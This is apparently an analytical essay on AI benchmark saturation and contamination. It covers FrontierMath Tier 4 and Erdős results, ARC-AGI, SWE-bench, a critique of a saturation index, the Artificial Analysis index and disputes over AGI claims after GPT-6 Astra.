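When Epoch AI added Tier 4 in July 2025, the best models solved about 5% of it. Wolf (2025) reports 6.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini, or three of the 48 private problems, in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*. The best score reached 48% in May 2026. In September, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that Astra "saturates" Tier 4 with 98%. The company's more detailed table, which the software company Vellum reproduces, gives 97.6%. The problem counts below are calculated from the percentages.

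| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score | Private problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | original | 6.3% | 3 of 48 |
| GPT-5 Pro | original | 13% | 6 of 48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | original | 19% | 9 of 48 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | original | 38% | 18 of 48 |
| Best score in May 2026 | original | 48% | 23 of 48 |
| Claude Opus 5 | corrected | 73.2% | 30 of 41 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | corrected | 87.8% | 36 of 41 |
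| GPT-6 Astra | corrected | 97.6% | 40 of 41 |

Early scores are not strictly comparable with later ones. In November 2025, Epoch AI let models use ten times as much text per problem because they kept reaching the old limit.

Epoch AI made a bigger change in June 2026, when it released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. An AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third, which people then checked. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 corrected and 7 deleted problems in Tier 4, leaving 43, two of them public. If it was impossible to get credit for any of those 19 faulty problems, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 62% on the old 50-problem Tier 4, and a model with 48% had already solved more than three quarters of the sound problems. The maximum possible score may have been higher, since some of the errors may not have affected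 the recorded answer.

Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that the corrections raised all models' scores but left their ranking mostly unchanged. The rise from 48% to 97.6% is therefore partly due to a better answer key. Errors in the benchmark had made the models look weaker than they were, as flawed tests did in SWE-bench. The corrections don't explain the gap between Opus 5 and Astra, because both were tested on the corrected version.

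Access to the solutions does not explain the final scores well either. Only OpenAI had access, yet Anthropic's Fable 5.1 solved 36 of the 41 problems. Astra must also have solved many problems that OpenAI had never seen. Epoch AI held back 20 problems, and if the only change to them was the deletion of up to seven, at least 13 remained. Astra missed only one problem in the whole set, so it would have solved at least 12 of those.

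Astra leads Fable 5.1 by only four problems, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Tier 4 is therefore close to saturated by Akhtar and colleagues' definition, about 14 months after its release.

It is less clear how much original mathematics the scores represent. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one of the Tier 4 problems. Although the problem was new and unpublished, Epoch AI concluded in a preliminary analysis that the model had found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint.

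### Problems with no known answer

If nobody has solved a problem, its solution can't have leaked into the training data. Epoch AI first tested models on unsolved problems with a benchmark called FrontierMath: Open Problems. In each task, the model must produce a specific mathematical object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that is hard to find but that a program can check. Epoch AI owns this benchmark outright, although OpenAI has bought access to the checking programs. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that two users got the first solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. Three other models, including Claude Opus 4.6, could then solve the same problem at least some of the time.

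Most unsolved problems require a proof of a general statement, though, so there is no object to check. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) therefore requires proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. The model must prove or disprove a conjecture, and nobody needs to know beforehand whether it is true.

The conjectures come from problems posed or popularized by Paul Erdős, a 20th-century mathematician who left more than a thousand of them. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs these problems, chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems that were still open in August 2026. He looked for conjectures whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. He acknowledges that the choice was subjective, and seven of the 68 are about a single topic.

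Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. The models had no internet access but could consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures (3%). GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in this run, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it because the attempt had cost $405 at Astra's actual prices.

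They then gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets, and it resolved five conjectures in total.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sets whose subsets have different sums) | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 (graphs that are almost two-colorable) | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 (primes that divide sums of pairs) | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
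| 548 (trees inside graphs) | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 (growth rates of edge counts) | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, of which the successful ones accounted for less than $5,000. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes breakthroughs of this kind as "real but still fairly uncommon".

The scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because finding a proof and writing it in Lean are separate tasks. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The ordinary written proof was 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the written version could cite.

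### Retrieval, recombination and new ideas

A problem listed as unsolved may already have a solution. In October 2025, people at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved several Erdős problems that Bloom's website listed as open, which meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers. This was useful, since specialists had overlooked the papers, but the model had retrieved the solutions rather than worked them out.

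Bloom's selection for the benchmark makes a repeat less likely. Mathematicians have studied most of the 68 conjectures intensively for decades, so a forgotten solution is much less likely than for an obscure problem. All models tested by the end of October had training data that ended in June 2026 or earlier, before the first known solution to any of the conjectures.

Astra's repeated attempts are further evidence against retrieval, because a model reproducing a stored proof would be expected to give the same one each time. Problem 126 concerns how many primes divide at least one sum of two numbers from a set of *n* different whole numbers. Erdős and Paul Turán had proved that this count grows at least as fast as log *n*, and Erdős wanted a proof that it grows faster. Astra's four proofs seem to use three distinct arguments, which give growth of at least *n*<sup>1/8</sup>, *n*<sup>1/3</sup>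 and *n*<sup>1/2</sup>. Its six solutions to problem 74 also seem to include three distinct arguments.

A previously unpublished solution can still be a recombination of published techniques. Adamczewski and Bloom say that many of the Erdős problems AI systems had solved earlier were obscure and could be solved with straightforward modifications of well-known methods. They add that even a famous problem may be solvable with a small adjustment that everyone had missed. Terence Tao, a mathematician whose 2026 lecture they discuss, likewise treats contamination by earlier literature as a matter of degree, ranging from reproducing a known solution to applying known results in ways that count as legitimate research.

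Problem 548 shows how hard it is to separate recombination from a new idea. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are linked by edges, and a tree is a connected graph with no loops. In 1962, Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that a graph with *n* vertices and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 edges contains every tree with *k* vertices, provided *n* is at least *k*. When *k* = 4, the conjecture implies that any graph with more edges than vertices contains every tree with four vertices.

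Astra's proof takes a graph with *m* edges and considers every possible ordering of its vertices. It counts the pairs made up of an ordering and a later position in it whose vertex shares an edge with the first vertex. There are exactly 2*m*(*n* − 1)! of these pairs. An inductive argument shows that if the graph lacks some tree with *k* vertices, there can be at most (*k* − 2)*n*! of them. So such a graph satisfies:

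$$2m(n-1)! \le (k-2)\,n! \quad\text{and therefore}\quad m \le \frac{k-2}{2}\,n$$

A graph with more edges than this must contain the tree. Counting the same things in two ways is one of the most common techniques in combinatorics. Choosing these particular things to count, and finding the inductive argument, apparently solved a problem that had been open for more than 60 years. This could be called a recombination or a new idea. The Lean proof can't settle which it is, because it guarantees only that the result is correct.

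The result on Problem 1 was more surprising. The subsets of {1, 2, 4, 8} all have different sums, and so do those of {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest number in a set of *n* numbers with this property must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2<sup>*n*</sup>. The best construction known before Astra had brought that fraction down to about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by constructing a sequence of matrices to show that the fraction can be as close to zero as one likes. Bloom found the argument more natural when he restated it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points.

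Bloom considers the proof of problem 571 the most difficult of the five and says it will take time to understand how it relates to the substantial existing work on the problem. He describes his informal summaries of the five proofs as placeholders until experts write full papers. He is more definite about three earlier AI solutions, including the one to the unit distance problem, and regards them as a watershed for AI in mathematical research. All three problems were famous in their fields and had been the subject of numerous papers.

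### Seventeen solutions by the end of October

The two-in-68 result soon no longer reflected what AI systems could do. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions by 29 October 2026. Many of these came from OpenAI, which released more than 700 proofs that month. Before the benchmark existed, Bloom had estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this caliber.

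OpenAI's solutions do not change any model's score, because they did not come from attempts under the benchmark's fixed budget. Tao objects to such announcements because companies publish their successes but not their failures, so outsiders can't work out a success rate. Failures can far outnumber successes, as in Epoch AI's own experiment, where Astra failed on 63 of the 68 conjectures even after repeated attempts at most of them.

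The published proofs will also contaminate the benchmark for future models. Epoch AI can correct for this by comparing models only on conjectures that were still unsolved when their training data ended. At the end of October, 51 such conjectures remained for the next generation of models.

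## How tests are passed and how evaluators respond: the cases compared

Since the 2010s, evaluators have repeatedly raised the standard for generalization, usually after systems did well on an earlier test. The table compares six cases. The last column gives the time from a test's release until the best scores left little room for improvement or a major user stopped using it.

| Case | Standard for generalization | How systems passed | Evaluators' response | How long it lasted |
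|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images and sentences | New cases from the same distribution | Learned patterns, memorized rare examples, shortcuts left by question writers | Rebuilt test sets, sentences that break a shortcut, harder tasks | ImageNet: about ten years; GLUE: about one year |
| GSM8K | New word problems that share no template | Larger models, practice on similar problems, choosing among many attempts | New matching problems, altered copies | About three years |
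| SWE-bench | A repair that works in a real program | Better programming, remembered fixes, fixes copied from a project's history | Renamed code, new projects, private tasks, maintainers' criteria | 28 months |
| ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 | A new rule learned from a few examples | Program search, test-time training, long reasoning, practice on similar puzzles | Puzzles built around models' weaknesses, then games | ARC-AGI-1: five years; ARC-AGI-2: 16 months |
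| ARC-AGI-3 | An unexplained game won in few moves | A better model that kept its reasoning between moves, perhaps practice on similar games | Separate scores for two harnesses | Under six months with retained reasoning; 62.7% without it |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research problems with unpublished answers | Better mathematics, sometimes with help from published papers | Unsolved problems with computer-checked proofs | 14 months |

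The recent tests lasted less time, but the periods are only roughly comparable because they end in different ways. How long a test lasts also depends on when new methods appear. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose slowly for four years, then very quickly once test-time training and reasoning models arrived. These tests are well known partly because systems passed them, so they can't be used to estimate how quickly a typical benchmark saturates.

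### Five routes to a high score

A system can get a higher score by becoming better at the skill the test is meant to measure. The six cases also include five other routes, which often occur together:

- *Stored answers*: the model saw the question or a near copy in training, as GPT-5.2 had seen some of the SWE-bench fixes.
- *Shortcuts*: some feature of the question gives away the answer, such as the word "nobody" in a sentence that contradicts another.
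- *Knowledge coverage*: the training data contain so many similar tasks that a new one requires little adaptation. Small models improved on GSM8K this way.
- *Search with checking*: the system produces many candidate answers and uses a check to choose or repair them.
- *Harness design*: the software around the model supplies memory, tools or a strategy.

Poetiq's ARC system is a harness built around a refinement loop. According to The Decoder's *The arc benchmarks fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, a version that ran on GPT-5.2 also combined several independent runs to make the final answer more reliable.

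These routes make a score misleading only when they would not work on the tasks that the score is supposed to predict. A stored answer is no help with a new question. Search with checking is useful for programming, since programmers can also run tests on their code, but much less useful for writing a legal argument, which has no automatic check. Knowledge coverage is an advantage if future work resembles the training data, but a problem when someone takes the score as evidence that the system can learn unfamiliar tasks.

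### What each response blocks

Evaluators have responded with six kinds of questions. The next table shows which routes each one blocks and which it leaves open.

| Response | Example | Routes it blocks | Routes it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder questions | SuperGLUE, ARC-AGI-2 | Methods that the designers tested and found too weak | Knowledge coverage, stronger search, better harnesses, and stored answers once the questions are public |
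| Altered questions | GSM-Symbolic, renamed code | Stored answers, and any shortcut that the change breaks | Knowledge coverage, search, harness design |
| Private questions | FrontierCode | Stored answers, unless the questions leak | Shortcuts, knowledge coverage, search, harness design |
| Renewed questions | LiveBench | Stored answers, until the new questions enter training data | Shortcuts, knowledge coverage, search, harness design |
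| Interactive tasks | ARC-AGI-3 | Stored answers if the games are private, and trial and error if moves count against the score | Practice on similar games, search within the model's reasoning, harness design |
| Unsolved problems | FrontierMath Erdős | Stored answers, until someone publishes a solution | Recombination of known methods, search, harness design |

Most of these responses work against stored answers, but none reliably blocks knowledge coverage. Harder questions can at first seem to block every way of passing, because designers often choose questions that current models fail. In a recent example, Artificial Analysis uses only 40 of the 70 research-level physics questions in version 2 of CritPt, leaving out the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on the remaining 40. If it also solved all 30 omitted questions, it would score 84%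 on the full set, and the 12-point difference would come entirely from the choice of questions.

Renewing a test's questions helps against stored answers for a limited time. LiveBench regularly updates its questions from recent sources. In *Beyond the leaderboard*, published on IBM's own website, Brodsky describes the company's LiveXiv, which takes new charts and tables from scientific papers every month. A developer can still train a model on last month's charts to prepare it for next month's. Scores from different editions are also hard to compare, as they were for the rounds of Adversarial NLI.

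Changing the questions doesn't control for differences in harness design. An evaluator has to use the same harness throughout or publish results for each harness separately, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* does. Search is easier to restrict, because evaluators can limit time, money or attempts, as in FrontierMath Erdős.

Knowledge coverage is the hardest to control because the evaluator must predict what developers will train on. One idea is to measure improvement during the test. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* suggests having AI systems play a series of games, rather than a single game, of something like Magic: The Gathering, because people get good at a card game by playing it repeatedly. It describes the evidence on whether AI systems can improve this way as negative but patchy. A model trained on millions of card games would start with an advantage, but its improvement from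 the first game to the last would still be informative.

### Sixty benchmarks and a saturation index

To find out how common saturation is, Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text benchmarks in a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They took most from AI companies' reports, choosing benchmarks that appeared in at least five, and added others to cover more languages and formats. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's properties and the scores of its five best models.

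Their saturation index, *S*, compares the gap between the first and fifth scores with the uncertainty in that gap. For a test of *n* questions and scores *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>5</sub>, written as fractions, the formula is:

$$S=\exp(-R^2),\qquad R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}}$$

The denominator is the standard error of the gap, except that it uses √*n* where the usual formula has *n*. *S* is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls toward 0 as they move apart. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very high when *S* is at least 0.9, high from 0.7, moderate from 0.3 and low from 0.01.

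Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, so √*n* is 100, and the first and fifth models score 95% and 94%. The standard error is then 0.032, *R* is 0.31 and *S* is about 0.91, which counts as very high saturation. If the fifth model scores 92%, *R* is 0.86 and *S* is about 0.48, which is moderate.

If the denominator used the full *n*, *R* would be ten times as large in both cases. *S* would be about 0.00007 for the one-point gap and practically zero for the three-point gap. The test with the one-point gap would move from the most saturated category to the least saturated one, even though its scores and number of questions had not changed.

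Akhtar and colleagues use √*n* because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the full *n* would make the largest ones look unsaturated almost regardless of their scores. This choice has some merit, since a one-point difference may be too small to matter in practice, and asking more questions does not remove errors caused by a flawed answer key. But the index no longer measures whether chance could explain the gap. In the example, a one-point gap is 3.1 ordinary standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about two of every thousand comparisons of equally good models.

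Using the full *n* doesn't fit their categories either. Five models of equal ability would get different scores by chance, and if their errors were independent, the average gap between first and fifth would be about 1.6 ordinary standard errors. That gives an *S* of about 0.07, or low saturation, for models that the test cannot distinguish.

Akhtar and colleagues give the details for five benchmarks. The last column below recalculates *S* from their figures with the full *n*.

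| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | *S* with √*n* | *S* with full *n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
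| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

When Akhtar and colleagues replaced √*n* with the full *n* for all 60 benchmarks, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with the old one, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. Their main result, that 29 of the 60 have high or very high saturation (14 of them very high), therefore depends heavily on the choice of √*n*. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation depends on it much less.

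The 29 probably also include some benchmarks that have stagnated. The definition of saturation requires scores close to the ceiling, but the index uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so every benchmark meets this condition automatically. LiveBench has the highest *S* in the table even though its best models score only about 79%. A stagnated benchmark can become informative again. In their conference slides, Akhtar and colleagues give the example of ARC-AGI-1, where stagnation ended when a new kind of model appeared.

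### Age, size and other explanations

Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The average *S* rose from 0.51 to 0.60. This trend is not statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors when Akhtar and colleagues analyzed all the properties together. They suggest that developers gradually optimize for a fixed target. Models also became more capable over those years, which would raise scores on old tests even if nobody had optimized for them.

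The other consistent predictor was test size; larger tests were less saturated. Part of this relationship comes from the formula. If a test had 100 times as many questions and every model kept the same score, *R*² would be ten times as large and *S* would fall. More questions allow finer comparisons, but the correlation is not independent evidence that they do.

Neither free-form answers nor multilingual content clearly delayed saturation. Tests with free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice tests. Multilingual tests were less saturated than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Tests written by experts did seem to last longer than crowdsourced tests of a similar age.

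Few researchers check whether score differences exceed chance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It also notes that saturation makes small score differences weaker evidence of differences in ability, though it does not prove a benchmark invalid.

### Do private tests help?

Akhtar and colleagues found no statistically meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. They conclude that evaluators should not rely on secrecy alone, and state in their slides that private test sets offer no protection once the distribution of questions is known.

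Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to support such a firm conclusion. Since 29 of the 60 were saturated, four chosen at random would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time. Even if none of the four private benchmarks had been saturated, the difference would not have been statistically significant by a simple count. The study can therefore neither show nor rule out a large benefit from privacy.

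Saturation is also the wrong measure of whether privacy works. A private test is mainly meant to keep stored answers from inflating scores, and it can do this perfectly and still saturate because models have improved at the task. FrontierMath's held-out problems are a likely example, since OpenAI's models did well on problems the company had never seen. The evidence from ARC, where developers could practice on public puzzles of the same kind, supports a narrower version of the warning.

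### The Artificial Analysis index

Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, released on 27 October 2026, is a weighted average of nine tests. Tests with private questions or held-out answers now make up 60% of the weight. Artificial Analysis reports that the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) is now 12 points behind the best closed model, compared with 3 points on version 4.3. At first glance, the wider gap seems to show that privacy makes a large difference.

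The open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 46 to Claude Opus 5.5's 58, although Kimi's developer had not yet released the weights. The best models with released weights score 32, which is 26 points behind Claude Opus 5.5.

The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) attributes the wider gap largely to private questions, which it says removed the score inflation caused by developers optimizing for public ones. Two of the programming scores it reports seem to fit this explanation. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the public Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67% but scores only 25.5% on the private FrontierCode 2.0, where Opus 5.5 scores 46%.

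However, those two benchmarks also differ in their requirements. Terminal-Bench requires a program to pass its tests, while FrontierCode also requires a change that a maintainer would accept. FrontierCode scores also don't separate closed models from open ones. According to IT之家, Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon scores 25.7%, almost the same as Kimi's score, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 28%.

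The widest gaps that Artificial Analysis reports are on two tests that are not private. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists each test's weight and whether it is private, which makes it possible to calculate how much four of the tests contribute to the 12-point gap.

| Test | Private | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Points added to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | No | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
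| HLE-Diamond | No | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Yes | 15% | 46% | 25.5% | 3.1 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Yes | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |

The two public tests add about 7 points, the two private ones add fewer than 5, and the other five nearly cancel each other out. Terminal-Bench-Science is new to the index, so developers may have had little time to prepare for it. That explanation does not apply to HLE-Diamond, a refined selection from Humanity's Last Exam, which appeared in 2025.

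Version 5 also widens score differences that have nothing to do with training data. The gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5's lowest and highest effort settings grew from 20 points on version 4.3 to 29 on version 5, and GPT-6.1 Sol's grew from 10 to 20. A model has the same stored answers at every setting, so contamination is unlikely to explain the change. The new tasks may depend more on long, careful work, which would also widen the gaps between models.

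Earlier versions do not show a consistent relationship between test privacy and the gap. In April, Artificial Analysis put the gap at 6 points (*Recent open weights model launches*, 2026). In September, it gave more weight to held-out tests "to prevent gaming" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It then added another private test in version 4.3, on which the gap was 3 points. New models came out in the meantime, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of privacy either.

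A better experiment would give the same models public and private questions of the same kind. Artificial Analysis has prepared one for AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, by choosing a public subset on which models score about the same as on the private questions. If later models score higher on the public subset than on the private questions, contamination will be a likely reason.

The overall ranking also depends on the weight given to each test. Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by only one point, and six models lead at least one of the nine tests. *BenchScope* (2026) tried 10,000 random sets of weights on a different collection of six benchmarks. The top model changed in 38% of the trials, and 23 models took first place at least once.

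### Rankings and abilities

A score of 95% can support a claim about how a model compares with others or about what it can do. Paul argues in *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities* that a ranking requires only that the test give consistent results, while a claim about ability requires that success carry over to tasks outside the benchmark.

Paul draws a testable prediction from this distinction. Rewording the questions without changing their structure should leave the ranking of models intact, while changing the structure should make scores collapse. For the first part, he reports a Kendall's τ above 0.9 between rankings on 264,761 paraphrased questions. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so more than 95% of pairs kept their order, ignoring ties. Models also largely kept their order on the rebuilt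 ImageNet.

Paul found two models that both scored 100% but differed about 40-fold in their sensitivity to paraphrasing. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reports a strong positive correlation between a model's score and its consistency across different wordings. These findings can both be true because a correlation across many models allows exceptions. A 40-fold difference could also be small in absolute terms. If one model changed its answer on 0.1% of paraphrases and another on 4%, the ratio would be 40, but both would be fairly consistent.

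Paul's evidence for collapse is weaker. He contrasts a score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 with one of 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3, but the scores come from different systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3, scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2. The scores also measure different things, because an ARC-AGI-3 score depends heavily on the number of moves. ARC-AGI-3 also requires exploration and gives no examples, so a low score may reflect a lack of the extra skills this demands rather than a failure to generalize the skill that ARC-AGI-2 tests.

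He also cites the 16-point drop from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro. These two tests are at least similar in form, but Pro's tasks are longer and many are faulty, so such a drop could occur even if the models' programming skill carried over completely. The altered versions of GSM8K and SWE-bench are better evidence for his distinction, because the experimenters changed one thing at a time.

Rankings can also be unreliable. Cognition's SWE-2 fell from third place to last between two versions of FrontierCode, perhaps because Cognition had prepared it for tasks like the earlier ones. Paul reports high agreement within cohorts of comparable models, and the ranking claim probably needs the same restriction.

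Schmon argues that because systems differ, a test score supports a claim about an ability only if someone has validated the test for the system that took it. Chen and colleagues' renamed repositories are an example of such a check. GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its SWE-bench score, while DeepSeek-v4-Flash lost less than a tenth, so no single correction for familiarity would suit both.

Schmon therefore treats saturation as evidence about the link between a test and an ability. When a model reaches the top of a programming test, its performance on unfamiliar programming work shows whether the test was a good guide to that model's ability. If it does badly on that work, replacing the test with a harder one of the same kind may only repeat the problem.

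He proposes that benchmark papers include a short *Validity Transfer Report* stating the assumptions that link a score to a claim about ability. This would take little effort, but its use is limited because most of the models tested on a benchmark do not exist when its creators write the paper. Checking the assumptions later requires either information about training data, which companies often keep secret, or new experiments for every major model.

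### Learning more from questions that models already solve

Evaluators can also keep a saturated test and look at how models reach the right answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests this idea on past models in science, mathematics, programming and cybersecurity. The paper groups models by half-year and calls a question saturated if the three strongest models from the previous half-year all solved it. It then tries to predict, from newer models' correct solutions to those questions, how well the same models would do on the harder ones.

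The best method had a language model compare two solutions at a time and judge which showed more ability. For 16 models released from mid-2025 to mid-2026, its prediction error was less than a fifth of that of a baseline that assumed every new model was only as good as the average older one. That baseline is easy to beat when models are improving quickly. Still, measures such as the length and style of a solution did not do significantly better than the baseline, so the comparisons seem to have picked up more than appearance.

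The method works best when the judge can see a model's reasoning, which many companies hide. Without that reasoning, the error was three to four times as large in programming, cybersecurity and science. The method was also unreliable over time, and in mathematics and science it did no better than the baseline in four of the ten periods tested. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which solved problems in a new way. A measure that had worked for one kind of system failed for the next, which is the difficulty Schmon describes.

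## What saturated benchmarks imply for claims of human-level generality

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI) but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Astra had just scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness, and had nearly saturated the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Others who saw the same scores disagreed with him, partly about how good Astra is and partly about what passing a test can prove.

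### Brockman's claim and the goalpost charge

Brockman hedged his claim, calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to Siegler in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here. Experts disagree* quotes him as saying that people may one day look back and decide that AGI arrived "about this time", perhaps with this model. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) omits these hedges.

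People who are impressed by such systems often complain that critics move the goalposts. AI historian Pamela McCorduck described this pattern, known as the *AI effect*, in her 2004 book *Machines Who Think*. Once a machine can do something, people stop counting it as evidence of intelligence. After Astra's release, a forum commenter, intenex, argued that a model and harness that can together get a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 are effectively AGI.

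Chess is the usual example of the AI effect. After Deep Blue's victory, critics dismissed the machine as brute force. They had good reason to change their minds about chess, because a narrow machine's victory disproved the old assumption that only a general thinker could play at that level. Astra is harder to dismiss this way because it also writes software, proves theorems and plays unfamiliar games.

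People who announce AGI can change the standard too, by lowering it. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that before Astra's release, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, had said that AGI already existed, meaning an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. After Astra's release, he again said that AGI had arrived, without defining it or giving further evidence, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026).

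### What benchmark makers said before and after

Critics move the goalposts if they say that passing a test is *sufficient* for general intelligence, then withdraw that claim once a machine passes. If they say only that passing is *necessary*, failing rules out general intelligence, but passing only removes one objection. They can then add another necessary condition without contradicting themselves, although if they can always add one more, no result could refute their position.

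Passing a necessary test is still some evidence of general intelligence. Suppose a generally intelligent system would certainly pass, and a system without general intelligence would pass with probability *q*. Writing *G* for general intelligence, Bayes' rule gives the odds after a pass:

$$\frac{P(G\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{not }G\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{1}{q}\cdot\frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not }G)}$$

Someone who is 10% confident that a system is generally intelligent should become about 69% confident after it passes if *q* is 5%, but only about 18% confident if *q* is 50%. Stored answers, shortcuts and practice on similar tasks all raise *q*. Much of the disagreement over saturated benchmarks is about how large *q* is.

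The table compares what the makers of four benchmarks said before and after systems did well on them.

| Benchmark | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | A general-purpose evaluation of language understanding | General language understanding is still a long way off | Gave up the broad reading of a high score |
| ARC-AGI-1 | A human-level solver might handle a wide range of tasks from a few demonstrations | Models have some fluid intelligence, but it depends on their knowledge | Narrowed a speculative expectation |
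| SWE-bench Verified | A cleaned-up test of real software repairs | Many hard tasks are faulty, and models have seen some fixes | Rejected the test as a measure |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Rapid improvement would be real progress toward AGI | Meaningful progress, but no claim of AGI | Little or none |

The charge of moving the goalposts fits GLUE best, because several of its creators abandoned their original interpretation of a high score about a year later. But they had separate evidence for the change, since models did poorly on GLUE's diagnostic set.

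In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet suggested that if a program could solve ARC-AGI-1 at human level, people could use a handful of demonstrations to program it to do many tasks that normally require human-like fluid intelligence. He called this highly speculative and warned that ARC might turn out to have shortcuts. His later verdict on reasoning models was more modest than this suggestion, but he had never promised that a high score would prove general intelligence. Language models can now learn many tasks from a few examples, so part of his speculation arguably came true.

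OpenAI, by contrast, abandoned SWE-bench Verified over faulty tests and contamination, not because it had changed its view of what a good programmer can do.

ARC Prize has been mostly consistent about what ARC-AGI-3 can show. It describes the ARC-AGI series as measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, so each test covers one part of what is missing. Its president, Greg Kamradt, says it made clear at launch that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. One user had made a similar point about ARC-AGI-2 in a forum discussion titled *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, writing that failing the test showed a system was not AGI but that solving it would not show that it was.

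Some of ARC Prize's public statements were looser. Before Astra, ARC Prize wrote that people could declare AGI once an artificial system matched the learning efficiency of humans. When it released its data on human players in April 2026, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Live Science reports that Astra then used 51.7% fewer actions per level than human players on average. Someone who had read only those statements could reasonably feel that ARC Prize had changed its standard after Astra met it.

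ARC Prize's defense is that its definition of AGI covers *any* skill a person can learn, and 135 grid games are a small sample of those skills. That defense is sound, but it means that although a large gap between people and machines on the games was evidence against AGI, closing the gap could not establish AGI.

### Robustness outside the tests

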